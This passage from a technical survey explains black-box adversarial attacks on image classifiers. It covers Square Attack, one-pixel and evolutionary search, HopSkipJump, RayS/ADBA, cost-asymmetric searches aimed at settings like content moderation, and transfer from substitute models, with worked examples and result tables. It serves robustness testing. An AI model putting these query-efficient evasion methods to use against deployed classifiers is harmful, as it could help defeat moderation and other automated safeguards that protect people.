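The 2ε in the third step is large enough to move a value from one limit of the budget to the other. If the sign is positive, a value at −ε moves to +ε, while a value already at +ε is clipped from +3ε back to +ε. After each proposal, the change is therefore uniform within each channel of the square, and almost every value in the image still uses the whole budget. A later square can overwrite an earlier one and correct a mistake.

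The schedule starts with squares that cover a fraction p = 0.05 of the image, and it halves p at fixed points. For a search of 10,000 iterations on an image 224 pixels wide, it gives these side lengths:

| Iterations | Side of square in pixels |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 9 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 6 |
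| 6,000 to 8,000 | 4 |
| After 8,000 | 3 |

The starting value of p is the only setting to tune. Large squares make rapid progress early in the search, and small ones make finer corrections later, when most large changes would weaken the attack.

#### Why squares

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum over one square patch at a time. A change can affect that sum most if it covers the whole patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square or near-square shape contains the most complete patches. With 36 changed pixels and 3 by 3 filters, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none.

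The proof concerns only the largest possible effect on the first layer, so it doesn't guarantee a lower margin. Experiments on a ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 give more direct evidence. Squares with one sign per channel needed 73 queries on average, rectangles needed 93, and changing the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs took 401. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the mean for squares from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. Every version eventually succeeded on all the images, so the design affected only the number of queries.

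#### The L2 version

Under an L2 budget, all pixels share one limit, so a larger change in one place means a smaller change elsewhere. The search picks two square windows at random, erases the change in the second and moves its share of the budget to the first. If the changes in two separate windows have L2 sizes of 1 and √3, their squares add up to 4, so the first window can now hold a change of size 2. The total stays at the budget unless clipping reduces it, in which case the search can use the difference later.

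The new pattern also differs, because L2 adversarial examples tend to concentrate on a few pixels. Each window has two halves with opposite signs, and the change is strongest at the centre of each half. Before rescaling, the change falls by 1 from the centre to the first ring around it, by 1/4 from the first ring to the second, by 1/9 from the second to the third, and so on. The search starts from a 5 by 5 grid of these patterns and uses p = 0.1.

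#### What it found in 2019

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on normally trained classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and at most 10,000 queries per image. These are the results for Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The query counts cover only successful attacks, and the figures for block search come from Moon and colleagues' own test.

| Method | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
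|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit method | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Block search | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Evolution strategy on fixed tiles | 0.8% | 630 | 259 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

Square Attack succeeded on every image for the two other classifiers, with a mean of 73 queries on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. A budget of 0.05 is nearly 13 steps out of 255, and these counts are weak evidence of how the attack would perform with smaller budgets or against classifiers trained to resist attack.

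The L2 results were less one-sided. With a perturbation budget of 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images on Inception-v3, against 9.8% for the bandit method and 35.5% for low-frequency SimBA. It averaged more queries than SimBA (1,100 against 651) because it also succeeded on harder images. On images where all three methods succeeded, it averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

Square Attack later became part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for measuring robustness.

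### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate changes instead of a single best image. It queries the classifier with each candidate, combines candidates to make new ones, and keeps those that score better. The best-known example in this field is the one-pixel attack from Su, Vargas and Sakurai's *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It sets an L0 budget of one pixel and allows that pixel to take any colour.

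Each candidate consists of five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search starts with 400 candidates, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). It uses differential evolution, which makes a new candidate by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to a third. Suppose the third candidate's pixel is at (10, 10), the other two are at (20, 12) and (16, 14), and the fraction is one half. The new position is then (12, 9), and the same rule sets the colour. The new candidate replaces an old one if it does better. The moves are large at first because the candidates are far apart, and they shrink as the population converges. Each round of 400 candidates takes 400 queries.

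Su and colleagues report that changing one pixel could make classifiers assign at least one other class to 68.36% of the images in the version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, and to 16.04% of ImageNet test images. These figures depend heavily on the images. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives untargeted success rates between 63.53% and 71.66% for three networks on the Kaggle version, but only 22.60% to 35.20% on the original CIFAR-10. The figures also depend on which attacks are counted. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reuses the original search settings but counts an attack only if the classifier classified the unaltered image correctly, as a success rate should.

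The one-pixel attack can change a pixel from black to white, an L-infinity change of 1 and an L2 change of about 1.73. It is therefore a poor test of robustness to faint changes across the whole image, since a classifier can resist one kind of change but not the other. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a less visible variant that changes five pixels and includes visibility in the score that the search optimises. The average change was about 19 steps out of 255 per colour channel.

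Evolutionary methods struggle when they have to search every colour value at once. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026), Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven general-purpose optimisers: a genetic algorithm, four forms of differential evolution, and two other population methods. Each optimiser had a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 rounds, or about 250,000 queries per run. The targets were a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

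With an L-infinity budget of 0.01, the attacks succeeded on at most about 5% of CIFAR-10 images, and no optimiser found an error on ImageNet. At 0.2, the genetic algorithm's success rate reached 97.4% on CIFAR-10, and several optimisers reached 100% on ImageNet. The success rates rise in steps of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 points on ImageNet, which suggests that only about 77 and 20 images were tested, so small differences between the optimisers mean little.

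At the same budget of 0.01, Moon and colleagues' block search had succeeded on 81.3% of ImageNet photographs with at most 10,000 queries. The classifiers differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Zarzecki and Arabas left every optimiser at its default settings, and none used the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to work together. A tester who attacks an image classifier with a standard optimiser could easily conclude that the classifier is robust when the search was just poorly suited to the task.

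### Bayesian optimisation

When each query takes a lot of time or money, it can be worth using more computation to choose the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts the margin for any untried change and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search then tests a change whose predicted margin is low or highly uncertain, adds the result to the data and refits the model.

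Bayesian optimisation works poorly with hundreds of thousands of variables. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which applies the method using only labels, calls a direct search over the 268,203 values of an ImageNet input practically infeasible. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) instead searches a much smaller grid and enlarges the result to image size, aiming for budgets of 100 to 200 queries. *You Only Query Once* (2021) designs one small tile and repeats it across the image. A smaller tile is easier to optimise, but repeating the same pattern everywhere may miss errors that need different changes in different places.

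Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack had a higher success rate than Bayesian optimisation even within the first 200 queries, although low query budgets are where Bayesian optimisation should do best.

*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) is a newer method that keeps all the pixels but models only the neighbourhood of the current image. It alternates between two stages. The first makes five queries at the points that will most reduce uncertainty about the local gradient. The second takes up to 30 steps, each with one query, and updates the model after every step.

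GRAPE's main change is in how the second stage chooses a direction. An earlier method, MPD, picks the direction most likely to lower the margin. Suppose the model estimates a slope of −2 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and −0.2 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both slopes have a 97.7% probability of being negative, so MPD ranks the directions equally. GRAPE compares the expected steepness of each descent, assuming the slope is negative. This is about 2.05 for the first direction and 0.21 for the second, so GRAPE picks the first.

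On MNIST digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, GRAPE needed 216 queries on average, against 719 for the best competing method. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.2, it needed 341, against 1,123. In another MNIST test, replacing the chosen queries of the first stage with random ones raised the mean to 371, still far below MPD's 827, so most of the improvement came from the choice of direction.

These results don't show that GRAPE is the best choice for testing an image classifier. A budget of 0.2 lets every colour value move by 51 steps out of 255, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Suwandi and Yin compared GRAPE only with random search and other forms of Bayesian optimisation, not with Square Attack or SimBA. One of their baseline figures also looks wrong. For random search on MNIST, they report a mean of 1,971 queries and a standard deviation of 498, with a stated limit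 of 2,000. If no count can exceed 2,000, the standard deviation can be at most about 250 with that mean.

### Why a search stalls

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a local minimum, where every change it can propose raises the margin, even if an error exists elsewhere. For example, a two-pixel classifier might have a margin of 0.3 when both pixels are dark, 0.5 when only one is bright, and −0.1, an error, when both are bright. A search that starts with both pixels dark and flips one at a time never finds the error because either flip raises the margin. It would succeed if it changed both pixels together, as a large square does, or restarted from a different point. Suwandi and Yin acknowledge that GRAPE can also get stuck after a poor start.

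Zarzecki and Arabas argue that attack problems have many local minima, because a simple local search run on the same images with different random seeds ended at different changes. This evidence is weaker than it appears, since the differences partly reflect where the search happened to stop. The search enlarges the change only until the label flips, then shrinks each altered value in turn. Even with the linear margin 0.5 − d₁ − d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the changes to two pixels, one run could end by changing only the first pixel and another by changing only the second.

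A poor schedule can also waste the query budget. If a tester allows 1,000 queries but keeps Square Attack's schedule for 10,000, the search ends while the squares are still 18 pixels wide, before it makes finer corrections. Andriushchenko and colleagues rescale the schedule to the number of queries available. SimBA's step size carries a similar risk. With steps of 0.2, the attack reaches an L2 limit of 5 after 625 kept steps, even if many queries remain.

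If the scores are noisy, the classifier can return an unusually low margin by chance. The search then stores that margin as the best so far and may reject real improvements. Querying the best image again from time to time gives a more reliable margin for comparison.

Unsuccessful searches can use most of the queries in a test. In Moon and colleagues' test on the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, the 480 successful searches took a mean of 1,261 queries, or about 605,000 in total. If the other 520 all ran to the limit of 20,000, they used 10.4 million, about 94% of all the queries. The published mean excludes these searches, so a tester who plans from it will badly underestimate the number of queries needed. Half of the successful searches needed no more than 356 queries, so a tester can save many queries by running a short search on every image first and continuing only where the margin is still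 falling. Images dropped early still count as unresolved.

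## Searching when only the predicted label is returned

A predicted label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface that separates one label from another. Random search from the original image therefore has no way to rank proposals until one happens to cause an error. Finite differences also fail because, as Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, a small change to the image usually doesn't change the label, so the estimated gradient is zero.

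Most label-only methods therefore start from any image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, and move it towards the original while keeping the label different. The starting image is often random noise. If the original shows a cat, the classifier is correct to give the noise another label. The image becomes an adversarial example only once it is close enough to the original that its true label is "cat". The search produces a distance from the original, which the tester then compares with the perturbation budget.

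### Finding the boundary along one line

The basic tool is binary search. In the toy classifier, with both pixels at 0.5 and the margin m(d) = 0.5 + 2d₁ − d₂, the tester can change the image by t·(−1, +1), which darkens the first pixel by t and brightens the second by the same amount. The label is right at t = 0 and wrong at t = 0.5, where both pixels reach the end of their range. The tester queries the midpoint, keeps the half with a right label at one end and a wrong one at the other, and repeats.

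| Query at t | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | wrong | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | right | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | wrong | 0.125 and 0.1875 |
| 0.15625 | right | 0.15625 and 0.1875 |
| 0.171875 | wrong | 0.15625 and 0.171875 |

The true crossing is at t = 0.167, where 0.5 − 3t = 0. Nine queries narrow the interval to less than 0.001. Along (−1, 0), which darkens only the first pixel, the same procedure finds the boundary at t = 0.25. The difficult part of a label-only search is choosing the direction. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.2, a tester finds an error along (−1, +1) but not along (−1, 0).

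Binary search also assumes that the label changes only once along the line. If it changes several times, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues choose directions by a random walk along the boundary. For an untargeted search, they draw random pixel values until the label differs from the original. For a targeted search, they start from any image that the classifier puts in the target class. Each step of the walk has three parts.

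1. Draw a random change and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Adjust the result so that its distance from the original stays the same, which makes the move sideways, and query it.
3. If the label is still different, move slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if its label is still different.

The search adjusts both step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways move, about half of these moves should keep the different label. The search shortens the sideways moves if far fewer do and lengthens them if half or more do. It also shortens the inward step when too many inward moves fail, and it has converged when that step is close to zero.

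With enough queries, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those found by white-box attacks. On a ResNet-50, using 250 ImageNet photographs, the median of the mean squared change per colour value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The median was 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, a white-box attack that treats the classifier as linear at each step. The Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations.

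The Boundary Attack also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, where a one-step gradient attack failed completely because the gradients had vanished. On MNIST, distillation raised the Boundary Attack's score only from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Brendel and colleagues call the perturbation sizes fairly similar, but the CIFAR-10 increase makes the typical distance about 50% longer, so distillation may have had a small real effect there.

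Ten runs on one photograph ended at two different changes to the image, similar in size, so a single run can stop at a local minimum, as score-based searches do.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards rejected proposals, although they also carry information about where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses answers from both sides of the boundary to estimate its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Here x is the original image and z is the current image, which the classifier mislabels. Each round has three steps.

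1. Run a binary search on the line between z and x, and move z to the boundary, stopping just on the wrong side.
2. Query B copies of z, each moved a short distance δ in a random direction, and estimate the normal from their labels.
3. Move z along the estimated normal into the region of wrong labels. In round t, the first step to try is the distance from z to x divided by √t. If the new image gets the right label, halve the step until the label is wrong.

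The next round's binary search pulls the image back towards x, to a boundary point that is usually closer than the last one.

The estimate in the second step is

ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(z + δu_b) u_b,

where u₁ to u_B are random directions of length 1, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. At the boundary the margin is zero, so for a small δ the label depends only on whether u_b points towards the wrong side or the right side. The formula adds the directions that point towards the wrong side and subtracts the others. The sideways parts tend to cancel, and the sum lines up with the normal.

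Three probes are enough to see this on the toy classifier. At the boundary point found above, the change is (−0.167, +0.167) and the L2 distance from the original is 0.236. Suppose the probes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). The labels are right, wrong and wrong, so the estimate is the average of (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6), which is (−0.6, 0.13). This is about 14 degrees from the true normal, which points along (−2, 1). A step of 0.236 in the estimated direction, followed by a binary search back towards the original, reaches a boundary point at a distance of 0.2238, compared with the shortest possible distance of 0.2236.

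Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so more than half of the probes may return the wrong label. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average answer φ̄:

ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ [φ(z + δu_b) − φ̄] u_b.

If z is too far from the boundary for the chosen δ, every probe returns the same label and this formula gives exactly zero. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright therefore choose δ and the binary search tolerance together. For an image with N colour values, they set δ to the current distance divided by N and, under the L2 norm, stop the binary search at a relative tolerance of N to the power −1.5. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, that takes about 26 queries per binary search.

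At an L2 distance of 10, δ is about 0.00007, spread over 150,528 colour values, so rounding those values to whole numbers would erase nearly all the probes. Testing a service that rounds requires a much larger δ and a coarser binary search.

The number of probes is 100 in the first round and grows with √t, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. The table gives the median L2 distance on a ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet photographs.

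| Search | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 9.75 corresponds to a typical change of about 6 steps out of 255 per colour value, and 0.84 to about half a step. The distances on ImageNet were still falling after 25,000 queries. The targeted search is harder partly because it starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a poor starting image can trap it in a local minimum.

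For L-infinity, HopSkipJump moves each colour value up or down according to the sign of its component in the gradient estimate. On CIFAR-10, this version found adversarial images within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same share.

### Searching for the direction with the nearest boundary

Cheng and colleagues turned the problem into one that standard optimisers can handle. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the smallest distance at which the label becomes wrong:

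g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 such that x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label.

The predicted label changes abruptly at the decision boundary, but g, the distance to that boundary along a given direction, usually varies smoothly because turning the direction slightly moves the crossing point slightly. For the toy classifier, g is 0.167 along (−1, +1) and 0.25 along (−1, 0), measured in L-infinity distance. Minimising g over all directions gives the smallest change that causes an error.

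Their method, OPT, finds the first value of g with a coarse search outwards in equal steps, followed by a binary search inside the step where the label changed. For later directions, it begins at the last known distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until it has the boundary between two points. It then estimates the gradient of g by comparing nearby directions:

ĝ = {[g(θ + βu) − g(θ)]/β} u,

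with β = 0.005 and an average over 20 random directions u. This is the one-sided version of the estimate that score-based methods use, with distances in place of scores.

Cheng and colleagues also needed no more than 30,000 queries to find barely visible changes that made a classifier built from boosted decision trees mislabel images. The flat scores that cause ZOO to go wrong on such trees don't affect OPT, because a small change in direction still changes the distance to the boundary.

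On a ResNet-50, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000. The ranking depends on the number of queries allowed. In the HopSkipJump tests, OPT's median distance was smaller than the Boundary Attack's after 5,000 queries, at 13.91, but larger after 20,000, at 5.26.

Each value of g takes a whole binary search, which gives more precision than the tester needs to decide which of two directions is better. *Sign-OPT* (2019) replaces the search with one query, testing the new direction at g(θ), the distance already known for the current direction. A wrong label there means that the boundary along the new direction is at least as near, and a right label normally means that it is farther away. For example, the boundary along (−1, 0) is at 0.25, and one query at 0.25 along (−1, +1) returns a wrong label, so (−1,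 +1) is better. To estimate the gradient, Sign-OPT adds up many random directions, each with a plus or minus sign from its single query.

*RayS* (2020) does not estimate a gradient. It handles only untargeted searches under L-infinity, where it can consider only directions that raise or lower each colour value by the same amount. It starts with one sign for the whole image, flips the signs in large blocks, and keeps a flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. The blocks shrink as the search goes on, much as in SignHunter, which compares scores rather than distances to the boundary. In the paper's own tests, RayS had a better overall success rate and query efficiency than OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump.

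### Comparing two directions in about four queries

RayS still measures distances by binary search, which takes about ten queries to reach an accuracy of 0.001. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these queries. It keeps the best direction found so far and a distance r at which that direction causes an error. It then makes two candidate directions by flipping a different block for each, and queries both at r.

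- If both labels are right, it drops both candidates.
- If only one label is wrong, that candidate becomes the new best direction, with distance r.
- If both labels are wrong, it tries a smaller distance, then narrows the range until only one candidate causes an error.

Suppose r = 0.4 and the candidate directions are (−1, +1) and (−1, 0). At 0.4, the label is wrong along both. At 0.2, it is wrong along (−1, +1) and right along (−1, 0), so the comparison ends after four queries. The tester hasn't measured the distance to the boundary in either direction, but knows it is shorter along (−1, +1) and can now work from 0.2 instead of 0.4.

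Let a be the probability that a candidate's boundary lies within the test distance. If the two boundaries are independent, the probability that exactly one candidate causes an error is 2a(1 − a). This is largest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so the comparison takes two attempts on average. Each attempt uses two queries, which gives the general figure of four. A refined version, ADBA-md, tests at the median of an estimated distribution of boundary distances, instead of halfway along the range, to bring a close to 1/2.

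In the experiments, ADBA-md averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round on six classifiers, and plain ADBA averaged between 4.3 and 4.8. Wang and colleagues argue that their calculation is supported because the averages are close to four, but this is weak evidence, since a round in which both candidates fail immediately uses only two queries and lowers the average.

However, the gain over RayS is clear. These results are for a ResNet-50 tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

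| Search | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA | 99.1% | 794 | 332 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 686 | 273 |

The HopSkipJump row is hard to believe. In the original HopSkipJump paper, the L-infinity version reached a median distance of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so well over half of the images had a misclassified version within 0.05. The image samples differ, but that can hardly explain why the row shows a success rate of only 12.7% with twice as many queries. One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues ran the version designed for L2. The comparison between ADBA and RayS is more reliable because both methods search the same set of directions for the same norm.

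### Adding momentum

Most direction searches base each step only on the latest gradient estimate. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents ARS-OPT, which adds momentum, a running record of earlier steps. ARS-OPT combines the current direction with the momentum vector to get a look-ahead direction, and estimates the gradient there with Sign-OPT's single-query comparisons. It then updates both the search direction and the momentum with that estimate.

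ARS-OPT combines the signs from q random directions into one vector and measures the slope only along that vector. On average, the resulting estimate is the true gradient multiplied by [1 + (2/π)(q − 1)]/N. With q = 200 directions and an image of N = 268,203 colour values, that is about 1/2,100 of the true gradient. ARS-OPT therefore divides the estimate by this factor before updating the momentum.

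Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the method, the gap to the best distance after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the distance function is smooth and convex, which would rule out separate local minima like the two that the Boundary Attack seems to have found.

The measured gains depend on the classifier. The table gives mean L2 distances after 10,000 queries in untargeted searches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller space of patterns. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another.

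| Search | Inception-v4 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT, probes from a 56 × 56 grid | 3.92 | 3.99 |

Momentum helped on Swin but slightly hurt on Inception-v4. Drawing the random probes from a coarse grid made a larger difference on both, for the same reason that tiles help score-based searches. In targeted searches with 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT beat Sign-OPT on both networks, by 12.69 to 16.28 on Inception-v4 and by 6.96 to 19.95 on Swin. Xu and colleagues claim better results than 13 earlier attacks, but that claim covers a family of methods, and their best untargeted results come from a version that also takes gradients from substitute models.

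### An evolutionary search that saves its queries

Evolutionary searches need many queries when only labels are returned, because they normally query every member of the population. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) presents DACES, a method that queries fewer of them. It builds on CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws a population of candidate changes from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and refits the distribution to the better ones. DACES ranks candidates by their L2 distance from the original, with a large penalty for those the classifier still labels correctly.

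The tester can compute the distances without any queries, and needs the classifier only to find out which candidates to penalize. In the typical set-up with 23 candidates, DACES at first queries only the one closest to the original. If even that one gets a wrong label, the whole population is probably still well inside the region of wrong labels. Once the closest candidate gets the right label, DACES starts querying the best six. It queries all 23 when at least three quarters of those six get the right label, which means the population has reached the boundary. This rule lets the search run for 80% more generations on the same query budget.

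DACES also starts from the original image instead of noise. It widens the distribution quickly until at least one candidate causes an error, and only then begins to optimise. On ImageNet, it searches a small grid and enlarges the result to full size.

Duwe and colleagues tested 200 images per network with 30,000 queries each, and measured the area under the curve of distance against queries, which is lower when a search finds small changes early. On seven ImageNet networks, DACES had the best average, about 146,000 against 186,000 for HopSkipJump. But CGBA, which searches along a semicircle between the original image and a boundary point, scored about 103,000 on a vision transformer, where DACES scored 214,000. On CIFAR-100, both CGBA and HopSkipJump had better averages than DACES.

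The unevenness is a reason to run more than one search. When Duwe and colleagues took the smallest change that any of five attacks found for each ImageNet image, the average L2 distance was 1.44. Without DACES, the best of the other four averaged 2.26. DACES added 30,000 queries per image, so the extra queries may account for part of the improvement.

### When some labels cost more than others

All these methods try to save queries on the assumption that each costs the same. In a content moderation system, though, one label may send the image to a human reviewer while another has no consequence. In the preprint *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) replace the query count with a total cost:

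total cost = c × (queries that get the original label) + (all other queries),

where c is how many times more an answer with the original label costs. Existing searches collect about equal numbers of both answers, since binary search and boundary probes both work best when either answer is equally likely. If c is large, nearly all the cost comes from half of the queries.

The framework changes both operations. Its line search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the end with the wrong label, instead of the midpoint, because a query there is more likely to return a wrong label. A query that returns a wrong label has weight 1, and one that returns the correct label has weight c. On the toy classifier with c = 9, a search along (−1, +1) from t = 0.5 tests 0.45, then 0.405, and gets ten wrong labels before the first correct one at 0.157. This locates the boundary to within 0.017 with a total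 weight of 10 + 9 = 19. Binary search reaches about the same accuracy with three wrong labels and two correct ones, for a total of 21. The advantage grows with c. At c = 1,000, the total for binary search was about 2.5 times as high. When c = 1 the method is ordinary binary search, and as c grows without limit it becomes a walk in small equal steps.

To estimate gradients, the framework moves the centre of the probes away from the original, deeper into the region of wrong labels, so that fewer probes return the correct label, which carries the higher penalty. It gives those rarer answers more weight in the average. Earlier methods for queries with unequal penalties treated the lower penalty as zero, and could use about a million low-penalty queries for every 100 high-penalty ones.

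The published version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026), reports changes up to 40% smaller in some settings. A tester can use the same formula whenever one kind of answer is more expensive, for example because a person has to get involved. The tester has to estimate the ratio c before the search, because the choice of query points depends on it.

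### Comparing label-only and score-based results

Many label-only tests measure a distance, while score-based tests usually measure a success rate. To convert distances into a success rate, the tester records the smallest change found for each image within the query budget and calculates the share of images for which that change is no larger than ε. For example, a median distance of 0.017 means a success rate of about 50% at ε = 0.017. The median doesn't give the rate at any other ε, so the tester has to keep the distance for every image.

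The two kinds of result are comparable only at the same ε and number of queries. The norm, goal, classifier and images should also match, and the search should minimise the norm used in the test. A search that minimises L2 can concentrate its change on a few pixels and fail an L-infinity test even when a suitable adversarial image exists within the L-infinity limit.

Two of the published tests nearly meet these conditions. Both used untargeted searches on ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The figures for Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, come from Andriushchenko and colleagues.

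| Classifier | Search | Output used | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | Scores | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | ADBA-md | Label | 99.5% | 686 | 273 |
| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | Scores | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| Inception-v3 | ADBA-md | Label | 99.8% | 377 | 148 |

Hiding the scores made the search about nine times slower on average on ResNet-50 and about two times slower on Inception-v3, but hardly changed how many images it caused the classifiers to mislabel. These factors are rough because the tests used different photographs. With a smaller ε or a hardened classifier, a label-only search would more often run out of queries before it got close enough, and its success rate could fall well below that of a score-based search.

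## Using a substitute model, including the pretrained parent

A tester who can't compute gradients on the target classifier can run a white-box attack on a substitute model and submit the resulting image to the target. If the target also misclassifies the image, the adversarial example has transferred. Once the tester has a substitute, each image takes only one query to the target, for the final check. Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute on labels collected from the target, but a tester can also download a public model trained on similar images.

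The toy classifier has the margin m(d) = 0.5 + 2d₁ − d₂, so its gradient is (2, −1). Suppose a substitute has the gradient (1.5, −1.2). Under an L-infinity budget of 0.2, moving each pixel against the sign of the substitute's gradient gives the change (−0.2, +0.2), which lowers the toy classifier's margin to −0.1. If the substitute's gradient were (1, 0.3), the same attack would darken both pixels and leave the margin at 0.3, so the example wouldn't transfer.

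Under an L2 budget, a step of length ε against the substitute's gradient lowers a linear margin by

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the tested classifier's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosines for these two substitutes are 0.98 and 0.73. With ε = 0.3, the first lowers the margin by 0.66 and causes an error, while the second lowers it by 0.49 and just fails.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

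Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list ten published explanations of transfer, and three of them come up most often.

One explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models is that models trained on the same task draw similar decision boundaries, so a change that crosses one model's boundary tends to cross the other's. The 2016 tests supporting this used ImageNet photographs but covered only undefended convolutional networks.

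Another is that the models' gradients point in similar directions, as in the formula above. The original evidence, from 2019, came from simple networks on MNIST digits. Djilani and colleagues tested larger models by computing the cosine similarity between the gradients of each substitute and each target on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Targets trained to resist attack had gradients closer to those of robust substitutes than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes differed greatly. Robust substitutes also did better in attacks on robust targets. This is a correlation across a handful of models, so it can't show that alignment alone causes the transfer.

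The third explanation is non-robust features, patterns too faint for people to notice but correlated with the labels. Two models trained on similar data may both rely on such a pattern, in which case a small change that imitates it fools both. The evidence comes from ImageNet and includes adversarially trained targets (models trained on adversarial examples).

Models that rely on the same features will probably also have similar gradients and boundaries, so evidence for one of these explanations is hardly evidence against the others. Djilani and colleagues mainly complain that researchers tested most of the ten with large perturbation budgets, small networks or undefended targets.

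### How well transfer works

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under common conditions. For most of the untargeted tests, they altered 1,000 ImageNet-style images using a ResNet-50 as the substitute, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, then tested the altered images on seven other undefended classifiers and five defended ones.

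The simplest attack, FGSM, takes a single step of size ε along the signs of the substitute's gradient. I-FGSM takes ten steps of a tenth of that size and recomputes the gradient each time. MI-FGSM adds momentum: before each step it updates a running direction v,

v ← μv + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁,

where L is the substitute's loss and μ sets how much of the old direction to keep. It then moves the image along the signs of v. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each classifier got wrong.

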